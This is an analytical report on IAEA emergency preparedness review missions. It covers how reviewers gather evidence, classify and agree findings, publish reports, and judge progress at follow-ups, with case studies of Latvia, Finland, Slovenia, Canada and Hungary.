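Even in the last case, the exercise would take up a ninth of the fieldwork. The team would give up a few interviews but see several organisations try to work together, which it cannot observe in interviews. A smaller test would take far less time. One reviewer could time a call-out of duty staff in about an hour. The IAEA could also lengthen the mission, as it was prepared to do around 2010 when a team was to observe and evaluate an exercise. Saving reviewers' time is therefore not a very good reason to discourage exercises.

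The burden on the host is a better one. An exercise needs a scenario, people to feed information to the players, evaluators, and staff who can leave their normal work for the day. Planning a large one can take months. In a small country, the few people who would organise it are also translating documents and escorting the reviewers, so an exercise could easily take the host many times the three person-days it takes the team.

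This objection applies mostly to exercises staged specially for the visit. GSR Part 7 already requires regular exercises, and the host has to send the team its exercise programme. A country with a busy programme could schedule the mission to coincide with an exercise it had already planned, at modest extra cost. This would be much harder for a country that holds a national exercise only every few years.

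Another difficulty, which the guidelines do not mention, is that an exercise agreed at least six months ahead, with a scenario chosen by the host, gives everybody time to practise. It would still reveal things that an interview cannot, such as whether two radio systems work together, but it would be poor evidence of how people respond to a surprise. In a review built around a witnessed test, someone other than the host would have to choose the scenario, and perhaps the timing.

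### Latvia, October 2025

Latvia's mission ran from 20 to 29 October 2025. Genaro Rodrigo Salinas Mariaca of the United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator led the team of six, which included experts from Bulgaria, Finland, Indonesia, Portugal and the IAEA. Finland supplied the knowledge of the region. Latvian is not an official language in any of the five countries, so the IAEA may have had difficulty meeting its rule about speaking the host's language. When few people abroad speak that language, the IAEA presumably sometimes has to choose between breaking the rule and recruiting someone with close ties to the host.

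The reviewers interviewed people from ten organisations, which BB.LV's *Latvia Not Prepared for Nuclear Catastrophe* (2025) lists:

- the Radiation Safety Centre, which hosted the mission
- the Ministry of Agriculture
- the Food and Veterinary Service
- the food safety institute Bior
- the Ministry of Climate and Energy
- the national environment and meteorology centre
- the State Fire and Rescue Service
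- the Crisis Management Centre
- the Emergency Medical Service
- the Pauls Stradins hospital

The list does not include the police, although a lost or stolen radioactive source is one of the more likely emergencies in a country without power reactors. Press accounts don't mention site visits or an exercise, but they are short and may well be incomplete.

By the same calculation as before, six people with six days for evidence had 36 person-days, or between three and four for each organisation. Canada's reviewers had less time for each, even though Canada had already limited its mission to power plants. The Government of Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Emergency Preparedness Review Mission to Canada* lists 39 participating bodies, from the armed forces to an ambulance service, and a team of eleven on an eleven-day mission would have had about two person-days for each.

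Nuclear Engineering International gives the fullest account of the Latvian findings. The team praised the Radiation Safety Centre for leading preparations despite a shortage of staff. It also praised the government's work on channels for warning the public and on psychological counselling for responders. Its advice included these points:

- Bring national regulations and the hazard assessment into line with international standards.
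- Set up a national coordinating mechanism, and give the Crisis Management Centre, which was new, a place in the national framework.
- Adopt dose criteria for protecting people, and operational intervention levels, which are instrument readings that trigger a particular action.
- Set guidance values for the doses emergency workers may receive, and arrange to register people who join the response without a prior assignment.
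- Arrange for monitoring of food and the environment, and set criteria for declaring an emergency over.
- Make sure that the main organisations have enough qualified people.

Reviewers could reach nearly all of these conclusions by reading regulations and talking to officials. The host already knew about some of the problems. Before the mission, the Radiation Safety Centre had drafted a regulation to replace rules from 2003, and it said it would use the reviewers' advice to improve the draft, according to World Nuclear News. An IAEA team had also visited in October 2024 to follow up its review of Latvia's regulator (IAEA, 2024), so the 2025 reviewers probably had a recent report to start from.

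BB.LV declared in its headline that Latvia was unprepared for a nuclear catastrophe, which went well beyond this evidence. The mission found that Latvia's rules and coordination fell short of the standard in several respects. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone tried to measure how well the country would perform in an emergency.

### What the evidence can show

Reading and interviewing are good ways to find a missing plan, an unclear responsibility or two organisations that have never coordinated, but much worse ways to find slow decisions, equipment that fails or staff who do not turn up. Latvia's draft regulation, released for public comment in November 2025, shows why. According to BB.LV's *Radiation Readiness Reimagined* (2025), under the draft the Radiation Safety Centre assesses an accident and prepares the information, the State Fire and Rescue Service sends the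 first notification, and the Ministry of Climate and Energy leads the response.

A reviewer could ask all three separately who warns the public. If two claimed the job, or none did, the problem would be obvious by the evening meeting. The reviewer could also compare their contact lists and ask what happens if nobody can reach the ministry. But the answers would not show how many minutes a warning takes to get through three organisations on a winter night, or whether the fire service would hesitate to send a message without senior approval, and the officials may not know these things themselves.

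Equipment is slightly easier to assess. On a site visit, reviewers can see whether a radiation monitor exists and when it was last calibrated. They are less likely to learn whether it works in freezing rain, or whether the crew on duty can use it when their trained colleague is absent.

Reviewers can count qualified staff and look for posts that depend on one person. They did this with some success in Latvia, and after an earlier mission to the United Arab Emirates the IAEA also called for enough qualified personnel to sustain a long response. But reviewers cannot learn from a rota who would come in when the roads are jammed and the schools are closing.

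Exercise reports in the advance documents may contain some of this information, but the host supplies them. Real events provide better evidence, and the IAEA examines those through other missions. One such mission reviewed the response to a drone strike that left a reactor at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates without off-site power. It concluded in October 2026 that the response had been effective (World Nuclear News, *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective*, 2026).

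Rehearsal by the host makes evidence harder to gather. The guidelines discourage prepared presentations during interviews, presumably because they take up interview time and let the host choose the subject. Yet the IAEA's model terms of reference ask the main organisations to present their capabilities and list what they consider their good practices and problems. Some preparation is harmless, and even a duty, since officials who had not looked at their own plan before a review would waste everyone's time. Reviewers need to check whether the organisations have the capabilities they present.

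One sign of rehearsed answers is that several organisations describe an arrangement in the same words but cannot say when they last used it. Another is that a senior official answers every question, including those addressed to the person who would be on duty. A reviewer can ask the deputy instead, or change one detail of the scenario so that, for example, the duty officer is ill, the accident happens on a public holiday, or the laboratory is already full. People who know the system can usually improvise an answer or say frankly that they have none, while those who have learned a script tend to return to it.

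Reviewers can also check what they are told against records. The guidelines oblige the host to provide additional documents promptly, so a reviewer who hears that staff train every year can ask for the last attendance list, and one who hears of a round-the-clock contact point can ask for last month's log. At a site, the reviewer can ask an operator to find the procedure and carry out its first step. These checks take minutes and don't require an emergency exercise, but the reviewer must be willing to be slightly awkward in a conversation that both sides want to keep friendly.

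## Writing the findings and publishing the report

EPREV reviewers record their conclusions as recommendations, suggestions and good practices. The IAEA's guidelines give a test for each, and prescribe fixed wording for recommendations and suggestions, which reviewers use for criticism.

| Finding | Test | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The host's arrangements fall short of the intent of a requirement in GSR Part 7 | "should" |
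| Suggestion | The host partly meets the requirement but departs from the safety guides, or meets it and could do so noticeably better | "should consider" |
| Good practice | The host does something better than most countries do, and others could copy it | No fixed wording |

For each recommendation or suggestion, reviewers must name the organisation responsible for acting on it and document the reasons for it in the report. They must not propose a solution. For example, they could write that the interior ministry should ensure that warnings reach people at night, but not that it should buy sirens.

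This ban leaves the choice of remedy to the people who will have to pay for it and live with its effects. But under the guidelines, recommendations should also be specific, realistic and practicable, and a reviewer can hardly judge whether closing a gap is practicable without some remedy in mind. If a poor country plainly cannot afford to close a gap, the reviewer has to either leave it out or make an unrealistic recommendation.

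Naming the responsible organisation can be difficult too, because many of the problems an EPREV finds involve more than one organisation. A recommendation addressed to "the Government" may be accurate, but it does not make any particular official responsible for acting on it.

The line between a recommendation and a suggestion can be unclear. A team makes a recommendation when the host falls short of a requirement, but it can make a suggestion when the host only partly meets one, which most people would say is also falling short. For example, if only two of a country's five emergency hospitals can treat irradiated patients, one team might write that the health ministry should ensure that the other three can, and another team might write that the ministry should consider doing so.

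The guidelines don't rank findings by importance either, so a missing evacuation criterion and an out-of-date contact list could each count as one recommendation. For both reasons, the number of recommendations is a poor way to compare countries.

Under the model terms of reference, reviewers can base a good practice on either the IAEA's safety standards or its technical publications on emergencies, but they can base a recommendation or suggestion only on the safety standards. This is fair to the host, which asked for a review against the standards.

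The guidelines allow reviewers to include only information that supports a finding and the context readers need to understand it. This makes it possible to write a report in a few days, but if the report doesn't mention ambulance crews, for example, readers can't tell whether the team checked them and was satisfied or never asked about them.

### Finland's findings

The 2026 mission to Finland shows how these rules work for a wealthy country with a large nuclear industry. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the team singled out as strengths a national mechanism through which public authorities, companies and non-governmental organisations keep critical services running in a crisis, and the Satasairaala hospital's plan for training staff to handle people contaminated in an emergency.

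The team wanted Finland to:

- establish a national coordinating mechanism for the preparedness stage
- develop a national radiation emergency plan that sets out roles, responsibilities and coordination at every level and in every phase of a response
- pass legislation on managing the radioactive waste that decontamination would produce
- improve its arrangements for protecting the public, emergency workers and helpers, for communicating with the public, and for fitting foreign assistance into the national response
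- increase laboratory capacity for testing food, water and environmental samples

The coordinating mechanism is the easiest of these to trace from requirement to finding. The paragraphs under Requirement 2 of GSR Part 7, on roles and responsibilities, require the government to set one up before any emergency, so that the organisations' plans fit together.

The team interviewed the police, rescue services and local authorities as well as central government. Olivier Isnard, the team leader, praised the expertise he had seen but said that Finland needed "more systematic coordination at the national level". The team listed Finland's existing mechanism for critical services as a strength, but presumably thought that it did not provide the coordination that GSR Part 7 describes.

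The team advised establishing a mechanism, which implies that Finland lacked one that met the standard. GSR Part 7 requires one in a "shall" statement, so its absence calls for a recommendation rather than a suggestion. World Nuclear News calls stronger national coordination a recommendation, although journalists don't always use the word in the IAEA's sense. The finding in the full report will probably begin "The Government should". Because the standard itself requires the mechanism, the team isn't imposing its own solution, and Finland can still decide who chairs the mechanism, who belongs to it and what powers it has.

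The missing legislation on waste is probably a recommendation for the same reason. The point about laboratories is harder to classify because the published summary lacks the detail needed. The team should have made a suggestion if Finland can already test enough samples and could merely do it faster, but a recommendation if a serious accident would overwhelm the laboratories.

An IRRS team that reviewed Finland's nuclear regulation in 2022 had also advised the government to strengthen coordination between organisations in emergency preparedness and response, according to the IAEA. Either the government had not done enough in the four years between the missions, or the EPREV team, with its wider remit, found problems that the IRRS team had missed. The summaries of the two missions are too brief to show which.

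### Agreeing the draft with the host

The team starts writing on the first day. Each reviewer is responsible for certain sections and adds relevant notes from the others. Every evening the reviewers send their text to the IAEA coordinator, who merges it into a single draft and returns it the next day with questions. The team leader reads the draft daily and checks whether the evidence supports the proposed findings.

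The host hears most of these findings in the interviews and evening meetings, long before it sees them in writing. The IAEA wants this because "it is better to have early agreement". The host receives the whole preliminary draft two to four days before the mission ends.

In the IAEA's sample schedule, the host receives the draft at four in the afternoon and has until noon the next day to send written comments. That afternoon the two sides discuss the findings. The reviewers finalise the text the following morning, and in the afternoon the team leader and the IAEA coordinator meet the host's representatives to agree on the executive summary and the press release. The exit meeting is the next morning.

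Twenty hours, including a night, is very little time for a government to check an English text covering a dozen or more organisations. Most of the comments probably come from the body hosting the mission and whichever officials it can reach that evening. A provincial fire service might never see the passages about it, so most errors have to be caught in the earlier conversations.

If reviewers disagree among themselves, the team leader decides how to resolve it. If a reviewer and an official disagree fundamentally, the reviewer must promptly tell the leader, who decides what to do. The guidelines don't provide for a dissenting note from either side, so readers see a single agreed text even if the reviewers and a ministry argued over part of it.

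After the team presents its findings at the exit meeting, nobody may add or remove any. The IAEA still edits the text and the host can comment again, but neither is supposed to change the substance. This rule protects the team from a minister who reads the draft a month later and wants a recommendation deleted. But it also prevents the team from adding a finding if an important document turns up late, and it takes effect only after the host has had its best opportunities to influence the text.

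### Does early agreement make reports more accurate or softer?

Checking the findings with national officials probably makes them more accurate. Reviewers working from partial translations will misread some laws and miss some procedures, and an official can often correct these mistakes in a minute. Officials also know which organisation has the legal power to act, so they can help the reviewers name the responsible party. A government may also be more willing to act on a finding that its own officials have accepted as fair.

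The argument that reviewers soften their recommendations is based on incentives. A reviewer who expects a long argument over a recommendation can avoid it by writing "should consider" instead of "should". The difference between the two is vague, so the reviewer may not feel that this is a concession. The host also has a reason to press for the milder wording, because the report may be published.

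The IAEA considers a major disagreement "very unlikely" by the time the host receives the draft. Early discussion could prevent disagreement by removing errors or by removing awkward findings. The daily drafts would be better evidence of which had happened. Someone could compare the early versions with the final one, count the recommendations that became suggestions or disappeared, and check whether the host had produced a document to justify each change. But the guidelines don't call for publishing these drafts. Reviewers are also instructed to refer journalists to official spokespersons and to say nothing about the findings, even after the mission, so the people best placed to know whether a report became milder can't say so publicly.

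The Finnish mission is a little evidence that agreement doesn't filter out serious criticism. The team told Finland, which has five power reactors, that it needed a national radiation emergency plan in line with the IAEA's standards, and this point appears in the public summary. But weak national coordination is an easy criticism for a host to accept, because it isn't aimed at any particular organisation. Acting on it would also probably help STUK, which hosted the mission.

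Publishing a finding that embarrassed one named organisation, such as a control room that failed to pass on a test alarm, would be a harder test of candour. The published summaries for Finland and Latvia contain no such finding. Reviewers seldom discover such failures through interviews and documents, so the absence of one doesn't prove that the findings were softened.

### From the exit meeting to publication

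After the mission, the IAEA has four weeks to edit the draft, the host has four weeks to comment, and the IAEA has another four weeks to deliver the final report. Ninety days after that, it puts the report on its public website unless the host has objected. For Finland, if each side uses all the time it has, the dates are:

| Step | Time allowed | Date for Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Exit meeting, with the agreed draft | | 2 September 2026 |
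| Final draft to the host | 4 weeks | 30 September 2026 |
| Host's comments to the IAEA | 4 weeks | 28 October 2026 |
| Final report to the host | 4 weeks | 25 November 2026 |
| Publication by the IAEA | 90 days | 23 February 2027 |

The full report does not seem to have been published by early December 2026. On this timetable, the Finnish government would have received the final version only about ten days earlier, so the report's absence is not a sign of reluctance to publish it.

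Finland does not have to wait until February to publish its report, as the IAEA encourages hosts to publish reports on their own websites. Lithuania's nuclear regulator released the full report of an IRRS mission, another type of IAEA review, on 20 July 2026, according to VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026). The mission had ended 52 days earlier, on 29 May, whereas the standard EPREV timetable allows 174 days. Finland will probably publish eventually, since the report on its 2022 regulatory review, the IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Finland*, is already public.

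A host can prevent publication of all or part of the report by writing to the IAEA within the 90 days. The guidelines don't require it to give a reason. Even so, the default favours openness, because the IAEA publishes the report if the host does nothing. An official who wants to keep it secret has to say so in a letter, and some colleagues may well question the request.

The press release comes out months before the host has to decide whether the full report will be published. A government could get credit for hosting a mission and have its strengths publicized on the IAEA's website, then block the report that explains its weaknesses. The rules allow this, though there is no sign that Finland intends to do it.

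### How many reports are public

The IAEA's online calendar shows which missions have a report attached. The table covers 26 of the calendar's EPREV entries, about half, and counts follow-up missions separately.

| Years | Missions counted | With a report | Without a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 4 | 3 | Malaysia |
| 2011 | 4 | 0 | Albania, Georgia, Latvia, Pakistan |
| 2012 | 5 | 4 | Serbia |
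| 2014 | 1 | 0 | South Africa |
| 2015–2023 | 12 | 12 | None |

Nineteen of the 26 have a public report. The IAEA has carried out at least 51 missions, so the total number of public reports is at least 19 and may be higher.

All 12 entries between June 2015 and June 2023 in the IAEA's list of EPREVs have a published report, compared with seven of the 14 earlier ones. Publication seems to have become normal around 2015, three years before the guidelines containing the 90-day rule came out. The list is not quite complete, however. It includes Slovenia's follow-up mission of 2022 but not the main mission of 2017, so the true publication rate since 2015 may be slightly lower.

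Before 2015, publication varied from one mission to the next. The IAEA shows a report for Macedonia's mission of June 2009 but none for Malaysia's a month later. Two of the hosts without a report, Pakistan and South Africa, had working nuclear power plants, so outsiders would have had good reason to read one. The IAEA also shows no report for Latvia's first mission, in 2011, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the country's preparedness had improved by 2025.

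A report may be missing because the host objected to its publication or, if it is an older one, because the IAEA never put it online. A public report may still be incomplete, since the host may have asked the agency to leave out certain parts.

### What a press release leaves out

Members of the public who read only the IAEA's press release on its June 2016 mission to Hungary will find a list of three strengths and five areas for further progress. The five areas include more training for medical staff in recognising the symptoms of radiation exposure, succession planning so that qualified staff remain available, and better protection for emergency workers.

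The IAEA had restructured its EPREV reports the year before, to match GSR Part 7. A full report that follows the current guidelines contains several things that the Hungarian press release does not:

| | Hungary's press release | A full report under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Class of each finding | Not given | Recommendation, suggestion or good practice |
| Reasons | Not given | The basis for each recommendation and suggestion |
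| Who should act | Not given | A responsible organisation for each recommendation and suggestion |
| Overall verdict | "generally well-prepared" | None required |

These omissions can change the meaning of a finding. "Improving arrangements to protect workers" could mean that Hungary had no dose limits for emergency workers, which would be a serious gap, or that it had sound limits and could explain them better to volunteers. The full report should make clear which problem the reviewers found and which organisation had to deal with it.

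A press release can also make a weakness look milder by presenting the same subject as a strength. The press release for Hungary lists the authorities' work to align their arrangements with the new IAEA requirements among the strengths, and continuing that work among the areas for progress. Both can be true, but a newspaper with room for one sentence could report either.

Under the guidelines, the host can also comment on a draft of the announcement, but the IAEA remains the sole author. The model terms of reference in the same publication instead describe a joint press release, so it isn't entirely clear whether the public is reading the IAEA's text or a joint one.

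The most quotable line in the Hungarian release is team leader Chris Dijkens's remark that the country was "generally well-prepared for any nuclear or radiological emergency". The remark is not one of the three classes of finding, and a team does not have to justify such a remark against a numbered requirement. Isnard's published comments on Finland contain no similar verdict, and World Nuclear News opened its article with the need for stronger national coordination.

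## Acting on the findings and checking progress

A host has two months after receiving the final report to send the IAEA an action plan covering every recommendation and suggestion. It can start from the draft plan included in the documents it sent before the mission. On the standard timetable, Finland's plan is due in late January 2027, about a month before the IAEA publishes the report.

For each finding, the IAEA wants the plan to give the action, a target date, the organisations responsible, the current status and the evidence that will show the work is finished, such as a revised procedure or an evaluated exercise. The entry on evidence is probably the most valuable, because it commits the host to something a reviewer can later ask to see. But under the model terms of reference, the host sends the plan "for information only". The IAEA doesn't approve it, and the guidelines don't call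 for publishing it, so a host can meet the deadline with a vague plan.

The IAEA then expects regular progress updates and suggests a brief report every year. The host should also keep its self-assessment in EPRIMS up to date. The host agrees in the terms of reference to request a follow-up mission, for which a smaller team returns two to four years after the main mission.

The guidelines set no penalty for a host that does none of this, and no procedure for naming a state whose plan is late. Outsiders can spot a missing follow-up by searching the agency's calendar, but they cannot tell when an action plan is missing.

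The guidelines also make the timing of the follow-up depend on how much the host has done. This is practical, since sending five experts is of little use if nothing has changed. However, the states that act least are then the least likely to have a follow-up, so the published follow-up reports probably make hosts in general look more diligent than they are.

### The verdicts at follow-up

A follow-up normally lasts at least five days. The IAEA tries to send people who were on the main mission, and they concentrate on the earlier findings, though they can add new ones within the original scope. They need to visit sites only where a visit is essential for checking an improvement. For each recommendation or suggestion, they choose one of four verdicts:

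| Verdict | Test |
|---|---|
| Open | The host has made too little progress towards meeting the standard |
| Closed, actions complete | The host now meets the standard |
| Closed on "progress made and confidence in effective completion" | The host has not finished, but the team is satisfied that it soon will if it keeps going |
| Closed, no longer relevant | The host's circumstances or the standard have changed, so the finding no longer applies |

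The confidence verdict allows a team to record a gap as closed when it still exists. There is a reasonable case for this, because a new law or national plan can take years to pass through ministries and public consultation, and a five-day visit may take place a few weeks before that process ends. Marking the finding "open" would put a government that has nearly finished in the same class as one that never started.

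But the verdict is a forecast, and the guidelines provide for no later visit to check it. Closing a finding also removes one of the host's reasons to finish the work. A verdict of "nearly complete" would have been much clearer to everyone else and just as fair to the host.

### Slovenia, 2017 to 2022

The IAEA's *Follow-up to the Peer Appraisal of the Arrangements in Slovenia* gives a verdict, with reasons, on each of the 31 recommendations and suggestions from the 2017 mission, so it shows how often the team relied on confidence. Slovenia requested the follow-up in March 2021, and a team of six led by David Nodwell carried it out in October 2022, almost five years after the main mission.

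| Verdict | Recommendations | Suggestions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, actions complete | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Closed on confidence | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Closed, no longer relevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In its *Report of the EPREV follow-up mission on preparedness and response* (2023), the Government of Slovenia told the public that "28 of 31 tasks are completed". That figure includes ten findings that the review team closed because it was confident Slovenia would complete them. The team judged that Slovenia had already completed 18 of the 31, which is 58 per cent, compared with the 90 per cent implied by the government's figure.

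Six of the ten confidence verdicts depended on a new version of the national emergency plan, which was still a draft open for public comment. With one of these verdicts, the team closed the recommendation that the revised plan should address all aspects of the international standards. Five months later, the government still described the plan as "soon to be adopted".

Another confidence verdict concerned the reviewers' 2017 suggestion that the country's central store for radioactive waste consider installing a radiation monitor. By 2022 the store had one near the entry door, but staff could not read it remotely or test its alarm because some of the equipment had not arrived. The team closed the suggestion, though it wrote that the monitor's usefulness for the site's emergency plan was "limited" until the equipment arrived.

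Some of the 18 "complete" verdicts cover unfinished work. The 2017 team had found that the national plan lacked a concept of operations, a short account of how the whole response should work. Slovenia added one to the draft plan, and the follow-up team counted this as complete although the draft was not yet in force. Another recommendation concerned the non-radiological effects of an accident, such as the need for counselling and social support. The team counted it as complete too, but noted that the plan did not address the long-term effects.

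By contrast, the team left open a recommendation that every response organisation should have an emergency plan, because those organisations were waiting for the national plan before revising their own. An analysis of whether they had enough staff was also waiting for the national plan to be approved, but the team closed that finding because it was confident the work would be completed. It seems to have treated the two differently because Slovenia had already done part of the staffing analysis. That is defensible, but another team could easily have decided both cases the other way.

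The schedule left little time for such distinctions. On the first afternoon, the team had a single three-hour meeting with the nuclear regulator and the civil protection agency to discuss 18 of the 31 findings, an average of ten minutes each. The schedule lists no later interview on nine of the 18, including the one on the national plan. The reviewers had read documents beforehand, so ten minutes may be enough to check an action that consists of producing a document, but it is not enough to find out whether people can use that document.

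Counting closed recommendations can overstate progress. In 2017, reviewers recommended that Slovenia make arrangements for an emergency caused by an attack on a nuclear facility. The interior ministry then prepared plans and police training for an attack on the Krško power plant, and the follow-up team closed the recommendation on confidence. But the same team observed that the national plan still did not integrate the response to such an attack with the wider emergency response, and it made a new suggestion to cover this remaining part of the original gap.

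#### From a recommendation to a changed rule

The follow-up report also contains good evidence that reviews can change what governments do. In 2017, the team found that Slovenia lacked a procedure, required by GSR Part 7, for identifying groups of people at higher risk of cancer after an accident. It recommended that the government arrange to identify these people and provide them with longer-term medical care.

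Slovenia's health ministry published guidelines in 2019 on treating and monitoring people exposed to radiation. On 25 February 2021, Slovenia amended its rules on dose assessment. Under the amendment, the Slovenian Radiation Protection Administration must estimate the doses received by workers, first responders and different groups of the public after an emergency, and use the estimates to identify the most exposed groups. The follow-up team closed the recommendation as complete.

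The same amendment was part of Slovenia's response to another recommendation, which asked the government to decide who would assess doses. The IAEA states that the government revised its documents partly for this reason, which is stronger evidence of a link to the review than the dates alone. But the evidence links the review only to a change in the rules. Slovenia had no whole-body counter, the instrument that measures radioactive material inside a person, so it would have to rely on the dose estimates to find the people affected.

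Some of the changes cost money. The health authorities gave personal dosimeters to 17 emergency medical units and four hospitals in April 2019, after reviewers found that some emergency workers had none.

The most convincing closure was of a finding about the nuclear regulator's own emergency team. Reviewers had worried in 2017 that long notification procedures would delay the team. The regulator considered buying a mass notification system but decided it was not worth the cost. It then held 11 unannounced call-outs, some on weekends and holidays, and found that activating the team took about an hour. The regulator ran these tests itself, but they produced a number that somebody could check, and almost none of the other 30 findings had one.

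### Canada, 2019 to 2023

In February 2017, Canada became the first G7 country to request a mission. According to the IAEA's *Peer Appraisal of the Arrangements in Canada Regarding Preparedness and Response*, the mission was limited to power plants and included the federal government and the two provinces with operating plants, Ontario (18 reactors) and New Brunswick (one). The team also took over the emergency module of an IRRS due three months later, so that Canada would not have to answer the same questions twice.

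The reviewers made six recommendations and six suggestions, and listed five good practices. They noted that Canada's self-assessment had already identified most of the problems and that work on several was under way. This reflects well on Canada's candour, but makes it hard to tell how much of the later progress was due to the review.

The government published its reply in the same month as the report, February 2020. The Government of Canada's *Canada's response* takes the findings one by one:

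| Finding | What the government promised |
|---|---|
| Recommendation 1: include security threats in a hazard assessment | Pass on any effects on off-site arrangements and update assessments and plans as necessary |
| Recommendation 2: justify and optimise protective actions | Document their benefits and update national guidance |
| Recommendation 3: improve protection of emergency workers and helpers | Review dose criteria and update plans as necessary |
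| Recommendation 4: have a detailed radiation monitoring strategy, with the resources for it | Set up a working group and review capacity |
| Recommendation 5: settle who manages off-site radioactive waste | Publish guidance and set up a working group |
| Recommendation 6: make detailed arrangements for ending an emergency | Document criteria and procedures |
| Suggestion 1: New Brunswick should consider a full hazard assessment | Update the province's risk assessment |
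| Suggestion 2: consider revising arrangements for emergencies caused by security events | Revise and exercise them |
| Suggestion 3: Ontario should consider designating medical staff trained in radiation injuries | Review the arrangements and "consider this suggestion" |
| Suggestion 4: consider continuing a review of federal governance | Consider strengthening plans in light of it |
| Suggestion 5: consider analysing minimum staffing and training | Review resources and capacity |
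| Suggestion 6: consider continuing to involve senior officials in exercises | Continue |

Canada published a reply to every finding, which is more than the guidelines require. However, the promises in those replies vary a good deal in strength, and the published version gives no target date for any of them. Two of the suggestions only asked Canada to continue something it was already doing, so it was almost certain to satisfy them.

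The second recommendation concerns protective actions around nuclear plants. Ontario plans automatic protective action within 3 kilometres of a plant and does detailed planning out to 10 kilometres, whereas New Brunswick uses 4 and 12. The reviewers objected that nobody had comprehensively justified the protective actions in either province, for example by comparing the benefits of sheltering and evacuation. They did not object to the different distances, but they thought a justification mattered for public trust in two different sets of zones.

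Canada requested the follow-up in 2022, and a team of six met officials and plant operators in Ottawa from 26 to 30 June 2023. The Government of Canada reports that the team closed all 12 recommendations and suggestions. It lists three grounds for closure (completed actions, confidence that actions would be completed, and findings that were no longer relevant) but doesn't give a count for each. Canada could therefore have fixed far fewer than 12 gaps by June 2023.

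The IAEA's press release suggests that some work was unfinished. It lists as a strength that Canada was developing a software tool to make the best use of its radiation monitoring resources, the subject of the fourth recommendation, but encourages Canada to persuade more organisations to fill in the tool's questionnaires. The team also asked Canadian organisations to distinguish more clearly between ending their own response and ending the emergency as a whole, which is close to the sixth recommendation. Canada had made real progress on both, including a new working group on monitoring, but the tool was still in development, so "closed" somewhat overstates how complete that work was.

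Officials also made the main mission sound more conclusive than it was. Health Canada titled a 2020 publication *Intergovernmental forum concludes that Canada is well prepared to respond*, but the reviewers' summary had praised a "well-developed and mature" system, which is a judgement about arrangements.

In Canada's other IAEA follow-up, reviewers of the country's nuclear regulation closed 12 of the 20 items from 2019, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *2024 IRRS follow-up mission report*. That is 60 per cent, compared with 100 per cent in the EPREV follow-up. Both follow-ups came after four to five years, so the difference is some reason to suspect that EPREV teams close findings more readily. But the two reviews covered different subjects, and the regulatory items may have been harder.

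### Hungary, and the three cases compared

The follow-up team in Hungary visited two emergency operations centres and a plant that sterilises food with radiation. Chris Dijkens, who had also led the 2016 mission, said that Hungary "has addressed the recommendations from the initial EPREV mission". Nuclear Engineering International reports several changes, including a published protection strategy, a long-term training programme for emergency workers and stricter requirements for plant operators. Hungary also hosted a full-scale international exercise in 2017.

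Yet three of the five areas for progress from 2016 have close counterparts in the follow-up team's advice:

| 2016 | Follow-up |
|---|---|
| Train more medical staff to diagnose the symptoms of radiation exposure | Make general practitioners more aware of the symptoms of acute exposure |
| Continue aligning arrangements with the latest IAEA requirements | Finish assessing whether the national plan follows IAEA standards |
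| Improve protection for workers in an emergency | Make sure first responders have radiation detectors |

Dijkens may still have been right despite these overlaps. Hungary may have trained hospital doctors and then been told that family doctors needed training too. Doctors also forget this training, since most will never see a case of radiation sickness, and new doctors have to be trained. A country can honestly complete such a task and face the same finding a few years later, so closing a finding is better evidence of a lasting fix when it concerns a written rule than when it concerns a skill.

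| | Main mission | Follow-up | Years between | Recommendations and suggestions | Closed as complete | Closed on confidence | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | June 2019 | June 2023 | 4.0 | 12 | Not given | Not given | 0 |
| Hungary | June 2016 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Slovenia | November 2017 | October 2022 | 4.9 | 31 | 18 | 10 | 3 |

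The IAEA warns at the front of its reports that readers should not compare the numbers of findings between countries. This applies especially here because Slovenia's mission was full-scope and Canada's was not, so Canada's clean result does not mean that it did better than Slovenia.

Both countries also exceeded the four-year limit, Canada by two weeks and Slovenia by nearly a year. The pandemic is an obvious explanation, and neither country seems to have faced consequences for the delay.

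### Countries without a follow-up

Hosts that invite the reviewers back may well be a small minority. In 2019, the IAEA counted 48 missions in 43 countries, which leaves only five return visits. Two of those were not follow-ups, because Russia's second review covered a different region and Belarus hosted a second main mission. If the total includes follow-ups, as the agency's earlier list did, at most three of the 43 countries had hosted one, including Indonesia and Qatar.

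Of the 29 countries reviewed by the end of 2012, at least 26 had not hosted a follow-up, although all 29 had had more than six years to invite a team back. At least two of Armenia, Pakistan and Romania, which all had working nuclear power plants, were among the 26. Latvia apparently had no follow-up before its second main mission in 2025. Some of the 26 may have carried out every recommendation without inviting anyone to check. The IAEA published the current guidelines only in 2018, so earlier hosts may never have promised a follow-up. The visits to Canada, Hungary and Slovenia suggest that follow-ups have since become more common, at least among countries with the staff to prepare for them.

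### What makes governments act

The prospect of a follow-up seems to work as a deadline, though only for states that request one. Slovenia requested its follow-up in March 2021, adopted its protection strategy that July, appointed an interministerial commission in August and published guidelines on radioactive waste in September. It had also done a good deal in 2019, so the deadline was not the only cause. Canada likewise described preparing for the follow-up as one purpose of its action plan.

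Addressing a finding to a particular body may also help. In Slovenia, ten findings named specific agencies or ministries, and the follow-up team closed seven of them as complete. The other 21 were addressed to "the Government", sometimes together with municipalities, and the team closed 11 of those as complete. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, and the tasks given to the whole government were probably harder. But the difference is consistent with officials paying more attention to a report that names their own office.

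Domestic oversight can check progress between visits. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Follow-Up Audit to the 2019 Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission* helped the regulator prepare for its 2024 follow-up. Such an audit has advantages over a foreign team's visit because the auditors can take longer than five days, read documents in the original language and come back the next year. The guidelines contain no request for EPREV hosts to arrange one. However, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2020) heard a presentation on the EPREV four months after the report came out, which put the plan for a follow-up in 2022 or 2023 on record before a domestic body.

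Publishing a review's final report supports this oversight by giving people a text to check official claims against. Staff at the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission submitted the *Canadian National Report for the Joint Convention* (2024), a report on radioactive waste, for other governments to review. They then made a small correction, removing two points about the EPREV follow-up because they were not in the IAEA's final report.

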